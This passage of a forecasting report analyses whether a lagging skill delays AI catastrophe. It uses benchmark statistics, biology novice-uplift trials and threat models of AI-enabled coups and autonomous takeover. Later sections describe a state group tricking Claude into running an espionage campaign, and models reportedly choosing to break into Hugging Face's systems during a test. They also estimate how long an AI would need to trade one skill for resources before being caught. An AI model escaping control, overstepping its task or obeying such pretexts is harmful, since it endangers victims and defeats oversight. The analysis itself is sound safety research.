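| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75 percent, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

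With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics. But the older model had already scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, which left little room for improvement, and even a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. A model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however uneven its real abilities were. The baselines also differ, since the mathematics baseline comes from strong competitors. Both models would look more jagged if their mathematics scores were compared with those of ordinary adults.

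Morris and colleagues present the example as an illustration of the method, and these problems would matter less with many harder tests. But J would still be limited because it doesn't depend on which skills are weak. The next table shows five invented systems. Suppose a route needs all four skills at the level of an average person, or z = 0.

| System | Planning | Hacking | Persuasion | Resources | J | Skills missing |
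|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.73 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1.73 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |

Systems A and B have the same index, though A lacks one skill the route requires and B lacks three. C and D both count as perfectly smooth, though C can do nothing on the list and D can do everything. E is fairly jagged but has every required skill. A more useful number for the gating argument is the smallest margin between a system's level in a required skill and the minimum needed, which is −2 for A and 1 for E.

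System A fits the conjecture that a very jagged system is less likely to escape control because it needs people's help. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on who those people are. A company that supervises the system can refuse to supply the resources it lacks, but a criminal who wants it to succeed may willingly provide them.

Morris and colleagues also recommend tracking a system's weaker skills as well as its strongest ones. Improvement in the weaker skills could mean that the system is becoming able to combine skills in a complicated plan. On this view, the change between the two Gemini models is a warning sign, because the average rose while the weaker skill caught up. Like the conjecture, this idea is untested.

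### Why scores rise together

The Claudiness analysis describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities at once.

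AI systems have varied in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The two worlds have different consequences for dangerous skills.

| | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous skill that nobody trains for | Improves along with everything else | Stays weak |
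| What closes a gap | Enough general ability | Someone paying for the right training |
| A model's result on a new and unusual test | Close to what its other scores predict | Hard to predict |
| If investment dries up | Progress stops everywhere, but one breakthrough could restart it | Each skill stops where its funding stops |

The gating argument looks more promising in the contingent world, where one skill could lag for a long time. But a lag would depend on what developers choose to train, and many dangerous skills have legitimate uses. Companies want models that write and repair software, which also helps with hacking. They also want models that sell things, negotiate and manage budgets, which could improve persuasion and resource acquisition. Skills with no legitimate market are the most likely to stay weak, but few of the skills on the usual lists are of that kind.

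In the deep world, developers would find it harder to maintain a gap on purpose, because they would have to train against whatever connects one skill to the rest. A gap could still last if one skill needed far more general ability than the others.

Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, and its models improved at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Stronger evidence is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be strange if general improvements were enough. This isn't conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

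The truth is probably a mixture. Kearns's finding about size suggests one possibility, that extra computing power raises many separate skills at once and specialised training then improves some of them further.

A good test would be to give models a task their developers hadn't prepared them for and see whether general ability predicted the results. This is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make skills look less correlated than they are.

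### The skills that benchmarks leave out

Most of this evidence is about academic knowledge, mathematics, coding and office work. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In autumn 2026 the index combined nine tests, three of knowledge work and two each of coding, science and general ability. None specifically measures persuasion, strategy or resource acquisition. Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from this company's leaderboard, as did Zhu, so their similar results are not fully independent and have the same gaps.

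A correlation of 0.7 between coding and science doesn't justify assuming the same correlation between coding and persuasion. Persuasion is expensive to test because it requires people whose minds might change. A realistic test of acquiring resources would need real money or a very convincing simulation of an economy. Researchers have studied some of these skills separately, but a general factor can include only skills that many of the same models have been tested on.

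*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to the skills on the danger lists. Its 11 domains include cybersecurity, biology, financial trading and AI systems' ability to improve AI. When the benchmark came out in early November 2026, the best model scored 12 percent. It has 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per domain. If a model solved half the tasks in a domain of that size, the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points, so only large differences between domains would be meaningful.

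Even so, the leading models have different strengths. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall score but was bad at software engineering. A buyer or safety assessor who looked only at the overall ranking would miss that weakness.

Its predecessor's scores are also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, it reports 72.6 percent, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The ARC-AGI-3 score also suggests that the four-axis model's forecast of expert-level AI performance on abstract puzzles in spring 2027 was too late.

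These percentages come from tests of different difficulty, so they don't form a capability profile. Most of the gap between 12 percent on GDPx and 100 percent on ExploitBench may exist because GDPx is a harder test. Comparing the results properly would take human scores on every test, or a minimum level that a particular route to catastrophe requires.

A score of 100 percent also sets only a lower limit on skill. Once a model reaches it, the test can't show further improvement, so weaker skills seem to catch up even if the real gap is growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty at METR, which is finding the skills that could speed up AI research harder to measure as they improve.

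For the gating argument, a full score in hacking is less of a problem than a missing score in resource acquisition. If a route needs hacking skill well below the top of the test, the assessor already knows from a full score that the model has enough. Lacking a skill that has few tests or none could still block the route. An assessor would have to build a test for that skill and set the pass mark based on what the route requires.

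## Estimating when a route opens

A missing skill keeps a route closed only until AI systems acquire it, so a forecaster has to turn each requirement into a date. The dates then combine by the two-step rule from the start of the report:

- Date of a route = max(arrival dates of its necessary skills)
- Danger date = min(dates of all the routes)

This rule is easy to apply to known dates, but forecasters have only uncertain ones. Project managers face the same problem when parallel jobs must all finish before the next stage starts, and they call it merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Congress's auditor, gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both will is only 36 percent, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22 percent. In the construction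 of a US Coast Guard ship, 57 activities led into one milestone. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of being on time, and the delays were independent, the milestone would be late more than 40 percent of the time.

### Four skills, each expected in six years

Suppose a route needs four skills, and a forecaster expects each to arrive in six years, with a standard deviation of three years. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, each skill has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between year 3 and year 9.

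Each skill has a 50 percent chance of arriving by year 6, but if the dates are independent, the chance that all four have arrived by then is 6 percent. The largest of four independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the last skill arrives after 6 + 3 × 1.03 = 9.1 years on average. A forecaster who put the four average dates into the rule would get year 6, about three years too early.

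The table shows how the result changes with correlation and with extra routes, each of which also needs four skills.

| Assumption | Average danger date | Chance that the danger begins by year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One route, independent skills | 9.1 years | 6 percent |
| One route, correlation of 0.75 between skills | 7.5 years | 29 percent |
| Three independent routes | 7.3 years | 18 percent |
| Three routes that share one skill, otherwise independent | 7.7 years | 17 percent |
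| Three routes, correlation of 0.75 among all twelve skills | 6.7 years | 40 percent |

Correlation brings the date forward because the skills arrive closer together. Each arrival date has a part that all the skills share and a part of its own. For example, a chip shortage might delay all four skills by two years without changing the gaps between them. Only the separate parts can make one skill lag behind the others, and with a correlation of ρ, their standard deviation is 3 × √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 this is 1.5 years, so the last skill arrives after 6 + 1.5 × 1.03 = 7.5 years on average, which halves the three-year delay. *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* notes the well-known general pattern that the largest of several bell-curve variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated.

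The 0.75 is a correlation between arrival dates, which nobody has measured. Scores on different benchmarks correlate at around 0.7 across models, which makes a high correlation between arrival dates plausible but doesn't establish it.

Extra routes also bring the date forward, because the danger begins as soon as any one of them opens. Each of the three independent routes still opens after 9.1 years on average, but the earliest opens after 7.3 years on average. If the routes share a skill, such as planning, a delay to that skill delays all three, so the average in the fourth row is slightly later. The last row combines both effects, but they don't simply add up, because correlated routes tend to open at around the same time. Even so, nearly 80 percent of the original delay disappears.

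Adding more requirements, as a sceptic might, delays the estimate only slightly. Doubling the list from four to eight independent skills raises the average time until one route opens from 9.1 to 10.3 years.

The gating argument is much stronger if one skill is clearly far behind. Suppose the forecaster expects three of the skills in year 6 but the fourth in year 15, again with a standard deviation of three years. The route then opens after about 15 years, whether or not the dates are correlated, and only a route that doesn't need the fourth skill could make the danger arrive much sooner. So the forecaster needs good evidence for the late date. Philosophical Multicore points out that AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and could write only short pieces of code, but by 2026 it was settling century-old mathematical conjectures. These examples are a little selective, since code and mathematics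 are unusually easy to practise and check on a computer. But they are still a reason to hesitate before predicting that a skill is far off just because current systems are bad at it.

### Thresholds are bands

In the example so far, each minimum level has been a known point. In practice, assessors can usually identify one level that is clearly too low and another that is clearly enough, but they are unsure about a wide range in between.

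Anthropic (2026) had this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that originally required stricter safeguards once a model passed preset levels of capability. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said those levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

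The definition of a level can also change. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for automated AI research, which refers to compressing two years of AI progress into one. The company meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. AI could reach those two levels years apart, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power. The following month, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

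Dividing the width of a range of scores by the yearly rate of progress gives the width of the range of dates in years. If the required level is somewhere between 50 and 80 points and a skill improves by 10 points a year, the arrival date is uncertain by three years. At 4 points a year, it is uncertain by seven and a half years.

The speed of progress can be just as hard to estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a human protein, which OpenAI uses as an indirect measure of skill in biological design. OpenAI said it was difficult to set a threshold, and chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 0.30, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 eight weeks later. At that pace, a model would reach the threshold in about another four months. But on a second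 biological prediction test, which also had a threshold of 0.60, the score stayed at 0.53, so extrapolating from it gives no date.

Uncertainty about the required levels can push back the average opening date while making an early opening more likely. Suppose it raises the standard deviation of each skill's date from three years to five, and the four dates are still independent. The average opening date then moves from 9.1 to 11.1 years away. But the chance that the route opens within three years rises from 0.06 to 0.6 percent, because all four thresholds might be lower than the forecaster thought. Reporting only the average would make the extra uncertainty seem reassuring and hide the higher chance of an early opening.

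One precaution is to act when models reach a capability level below the one of concern. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold by showing that the model had not reached an easier milestone. This gives some warning but can also cause false alarms. Once models pass the milestone, the company has to judge the harder threshold directly. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule that threshold out with confidence.

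### The last piece may complete a stronger system

Even a correct forecast of a long delay may not be reassuring. While the last skill is missing, the others keep improving, so the first system to have them all could be much more dangerous than one that had acquired them at the same time.

The O-ring formula shows how much this might matter. Suppose a skill at its minimum level gets its step of the plan right 80 percent of the time. If all four skills reach that level together, the plan has a 41 percent chance of success. If three of them have had years to improve and now work 99 percent of the time, the plan has a 78 percent chance when the fourth reaches its minimum level. People may also have given AI systems more access by then, because the systems would have been useful but not yet able to do the worst things.

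OpenAI's risk ratings show one capability growing while another lagged. The company's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and rates each against two levels, High and the more serious Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated its July models as High in the first two categories but not in self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, but it fell short of the High mark on a test of debugging AI research. Self-improvement reached High only in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

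This took about four months. It is only an analogy for a route to catastrophe, because OpenAI doesn't claim that a catastrophe needs all three capabilities, and High in one category isn't equivalent to High in another. But it shows that a lagging skill doesn't slow progress in the others.

### When the delay would help

The natural reply is that people can use the time to study each dangerous skill before a system can combine it with the rest, and to build defences against it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they urge more work on adapting to those systems.

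Helen Toner describes a similar window, the "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. After the best models gain a dangerous ability, it often takes only a couple of years before models that run on a home computer have it too. During that time, governments could help hospitals and power companies improve their security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner's window starts when a capability first appears, so it can follow the window in the gating argument, which ends when the last capability appears. Defenders may therefore have longer than the danger date suggests to prepare for misuse by people who can't get access to the best models.

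The four-skill example gives a rough idea of how long the first window might last. If the arrival dates are independent, the third skill arrives after 6.9 years on average and the fourth after 9.1, which leaves 2.2 years with a single skill missing. A correlation of 0.75 between the dates shortens this gap to 1.1 years.

Whether that is enough depends mainly on whether defences improve faster than the skills they defend against. Suppose an attacker's skills improve by 10 points a year during a five-year wait. If defences improve by 12 points a year, the wait narrows the attacker's lead by 10 points, but if they improve by 6, it widens the lead by 20. Hacking skill can be used directly for defence, but an equivalent use for persuasion is harder to see. When GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system during testing, OpenAI had it write reports and patches,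 and passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

Somebody also has to notice the window and act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of the company's thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to take precautions. In February 2026, it reported that this had mostly not happened, partly because the evidence was ambiguous and partly because governments had moved slowly. Anthropic did build stronger safeguards because of the thresholds, and activated them in May 2025. So there is some evidence that a warning can change one company's behavior, but much less that it can change the behavior of companies and governments in general.

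For an autonomous takeover, a system's behaviour while it lacks a necessary skill must also be a reasonable guide to its behaviour once it has that skill. It might not be, because a system with harmful goals has little reason to attempt a takeover that it expects to fail. Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.

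Automated AI research could bring that about. Even if it isn't enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, it could make all the missing skills arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the speed of progress. If AI reaches that threshold in year 4, a skill that would otherwise have arrived in year 12 arrives in year 8, because eight years of progress now take four. The gaps between skills would also halve, so the 1.1 years between the third and fourth would shrink to about seven months. Development of a skill that depends on slow physical experiments or on experience with real people might speed up much less, and that skill would then be the most likely to keep the route closed.

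## Counting the skills that people supply

A skill that AI still lacks can't keep a route closed if the person using the AI already has it. In the earlier four-skill example, a criminal group with its own planners, negotiators and money needs AI only for the hacking, so its route opens in year 3, while someone with none of the four skills has to wait until year 12. For misuse, the date formula therefore covers only the skills that a particular user lacks:

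- Date for one user = max(arrival dates of the skills that the user lacks)
- Danger date for misuse = min(dates of all the users who want to cause the harm)

The table shows who would typically supply each thing that a harmful project needs.

| Need | Novice using AI | Expert group or state | Official seizing power | Autonomous takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Novice | Group | Official | AI |
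| Planning | Mostly AI | Group | Official, with AI's help | AI |
| Expertise | AI | Group, with AI filling gaps | AI, in place of staff who might refuse | AI |
| Money | Novice, often too little | Group | The state | AI has to get it |
| Physical access | Novice | Group | The state | AI has to get it |
| Secrecy | Novice, with AI's advice | Group | Official, behind a legal pretext | AI |
| Persistence | Novice | Group | Official and AI | AI |

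The AI has to supply or obtain all seven only when it acts alone.

These entries are judgements about typical cases, and a shorter list isn't always an easier one. Teaching a beginner to do laboratory work may demand more of an AI than answering a specialist's question. People also misunderstand advice, lose interest and get caught, so a novice who could supply persistence may in practice supply very little.

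### The Active Site trial

The best evidence about novices comes from a laboratory trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Three of the tasks, which Active Site calls the core tasks, together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

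Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

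| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 percent | 55 percent |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| Measuring RNA | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without, so a few lucky or unlucky participants could have reversed the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Active Site had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

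Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

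The trial gives the gating argument some support. METR points out that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If novices had lacked only expert answers, access to o3 and similar models should have made a large difference. It did not, so most novices evidently lacked something else as well.

But nine participants completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. Multiplying the success rates for the core tasks, as the O-ring formula does, predicts that about 2 percent of the AI group and 1 percent of the internet group would complete all three. The real figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. But the gap also suggests that some people were good at all three tasks, and an assessor who considers only the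 average novice will miss them.

Hong and colleagues also didn't require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous process, which made success easier than it would be in a real project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, while a determined attacker might have years and knowledgeable friends.

### Computer tasks and newer models

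AI helped novices far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight collections, and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the collections without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

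That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and participants necessarily knew whether they were using AI. Even so, the effect is too large for these problems to fully explain. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the contrast with the laboratory trial must come mainly from the tasks and the people rather than from better AI.

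Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them, so on those tasks the person was the weak link. The same may have been true in the laboratory, where 40 percent of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later attributed more of the novices' failure to the models. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they reviewed transcripts from the Active Site trial with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. This changes the forecast, because better chatbots might not help novices much if they failed for lack of manual skill. If bad advice caused the failures, part of the barrier was a weakness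 in AI that developers are quickly correcting.

The obvious test would be to repeat the trial with newer models, but most published trials of newer models have not included laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study comparing how well novices could write a laboratory plan with an early version of Beam and with an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also measures only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3, and both might help much more than the internet does. Reflection's wet-lab trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

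Older trials are too small to settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI that could easily have been due to chance.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In METR's account of the trial's lessons, Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, proposes running about two such trials a year to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. This would be reasonable for models that a company can still restrict after release, but it would not help with a model that anyone has already been able to download.

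### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. Some biosecurity researchers think the need for it still keeps biological weapons out of most people's reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the example of a Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. Its staff had samples and detailed instructions from the institute that had designed the weapon, but production took five years. They succeeded only after the designers came to work beside them, and they had to adapt the process to local conditions.

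In her view, AI doesn't remove this barrier, because a chatbot still only gives instructions, and a beginner can't tell when they are wrong. She adds that some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A weapon also has to go through several stages after the agent is designed, each requiring its own skills. Tests of how well AI helps with the first stage may therefore be weak evidence of whether a project would succeed.

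*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so governments shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. Three SecureBio researchers and their co-authors wrote the paper, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because it depends on sterile technique and judging cell health by eye. More than half of the participants without AI managed it within eight weeks. But only about 6 percent of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with the laboratory provided.

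Much of the disagreement comes from people having different projects in mind. The Soviet plant was producing a weapon for a state, which required an organisation. Jia and colleagues discuss the easiest project that could cause serious harm. Tacit knowledge could be indispensable on one route and only helpful on another, so an assessor should judge its importance separately for each route.

Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot followed scripts written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly.

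A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes further, using AI agents to turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the equipment that carries them out. However, Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with equipment failures. The expertise had moved from the user to the laboratory's staff. An attacker would need less skill but would have to own such a laboratory or get past the people who run one, which makes access the more important barrier.

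### Novices, experts and Righetti's model

If tacit knowledge matters, AI may be more dangerous when used by people who already have some. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to test and refine many more designs than before. On this view, trials with novices give a late warning, because a model that can help novices has probably been helping experts for some time.

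The main argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model that takes both ability and numbers into account. It covers attacks by one to five people who try to start an epidemic without the support of a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

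- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, without the authorities stopping them.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

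Righetti estimated these from case studies, interviews, statistics and surveys of experts and forecasters. He then asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The last column of the table multiplies his estimates of A, L and R.

| Group | People with enough money | Share able to make the virus, without and with such AI | Capable people who would try each year, without and with such AI |
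|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20 and 40 percent | 0.009 and 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1 and 11 percent | 0.006 and 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1 and 1 percent | 0.002 and 0.040 |

Trained biologists are less than 0.1 percent of the population in the model, but without the AI they account for about half of the capable people who would try. The AI reduces their share to about a tenth. So experts matter more while AI can help only people who already know a lot, but novices could overtake them once AI improves enough to teach beginners.

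For the whole model, Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the higher probability is very wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave somewhat lower median estimates, from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. The model leaves out state programmes and expert groups of more than five people, so it may understate how much uplift to experts matters.

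Persistence affects the estimates for L. Among people willing to spend at least a month on such a project, Righetti estimates that 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six and 8 percent for a year. An AI that could teach someone the necessary skills in a year would therefore help few of them. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to teach quickly enough to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

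Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step blocks every attack. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one slice raises the risk, and removing several can multiply it. For example, if AI doubles the chance of success at each of three steps, the chance of completing all three rises eightfold, even if no step was impossible before. This fits poorly with the gating argument, in which improvements make no difference until the last missing skill is available.

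The largest plausible effect in the trial was 6.9 percentage points, below Righetti's threshold of 10, and the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of his scenario.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. After learning the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

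The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk only about doubled, to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought that other barriers would still stop most attackers. Their estimate also included laboratory accidents, and training novices better would do little to change that risk. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, they expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed. That could be too low if better advice makes as much difference as Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest.

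### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Hacking needs no manual skill, so AI can take over much more of the work. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

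Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the AI, and falsely presented the attack to Claude as legitimate security testing. Claude examined the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from studying a target to breaking in.

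An AI can do a large share of the work without having a large share of the necessary skills. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results. The group also supplied the intent, chose the targets and decided when to proceed. If those contributions were indispensable, Claude couldn't have run the campaign alone, but this didn't protect the victims because the group was there to contribute.

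People contributed much less when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI supplied the models, the computers and a test to pass, but the models themselves chose the target and decided to attack it. The espionage group had still been involved in both decisions in Anthropic's account, published no more than eight months earlier.

### Officials who already hold power

An official who wants to seize power starts with most of what an AI would have to acquire. A head of government already has a budget, access to secret information, and command of soldiers and police. But such a leader usually lacks enough people willing to help. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak a plan or fail to carry it out.

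Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They identify three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government could replace officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but follow hidden instructions, and then wait for the government or army to adopt them.
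- **Exclusive access.** A small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole use of systems that are exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons development.

These ways of taking power require AI to have different skills. Replacing soldiers would require robots or autonomous weapons that could hold territory, and those may arrive late. Replacing analysts, administrators or people who monitor communications would mostly require office skills, which AI is acquiring much sooner. A leader who still has some loyal troops might need AI only for the office work. The AI doesn't need goals of its own in any of these cases, and a sitting leader doesn't need it to earn money or escape anyone's control.

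The leader's authority still has limits. Courts can rule against a leader, parliaments can withhold money, and rival commanders may have AI of their own. A coup also becomes harder if several institutions have access to equally capable AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing powerful capabilities among more than one group, checking systems for hidden loyalties, and making AI refuse to help with a coup.

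That refusal matters because an AI that reliably follows its operator's instructions is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an operator who wants to seize it. The missing requirement for an AI takeover might be the AI's willingness to disobey, while for a coup it might be reliable obedience, which developers are working hard to improve.

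## Testing whether one superhuman skill would be enough

An AI acting alone has no accomplice to fill its gaps, at least at the start, but it might use one outstanding skill to get everything else. If so, the first skill to become superhuman could matter more for the danger date than the last one to mature. People who argue that a single skill is enough may mean any of three things:

1. The skill could cause a catastrophe directly, with no help from other skills.
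2. The AI could exchange the skill for whatever it lacks, for example by stealing money and hiring people with it.
3. The AI could complete that exchange before anyone stopped it.

The second claim counts against the gating argument only if the third is also true. An AI that needs five years to turn hacking into money, helpers and equipment won't succeed if people notice within six months and shut it down.

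Even a small monthly chance of discovery becomes large over time. If people have a 10 percent chance each month of catching and stopping the AI, it has a 73 percent chance of completing an exchange that takes three months, 28 percent for one that takes a year, and 8 percent for one that takes two years.

### Bostrom's exchange argument

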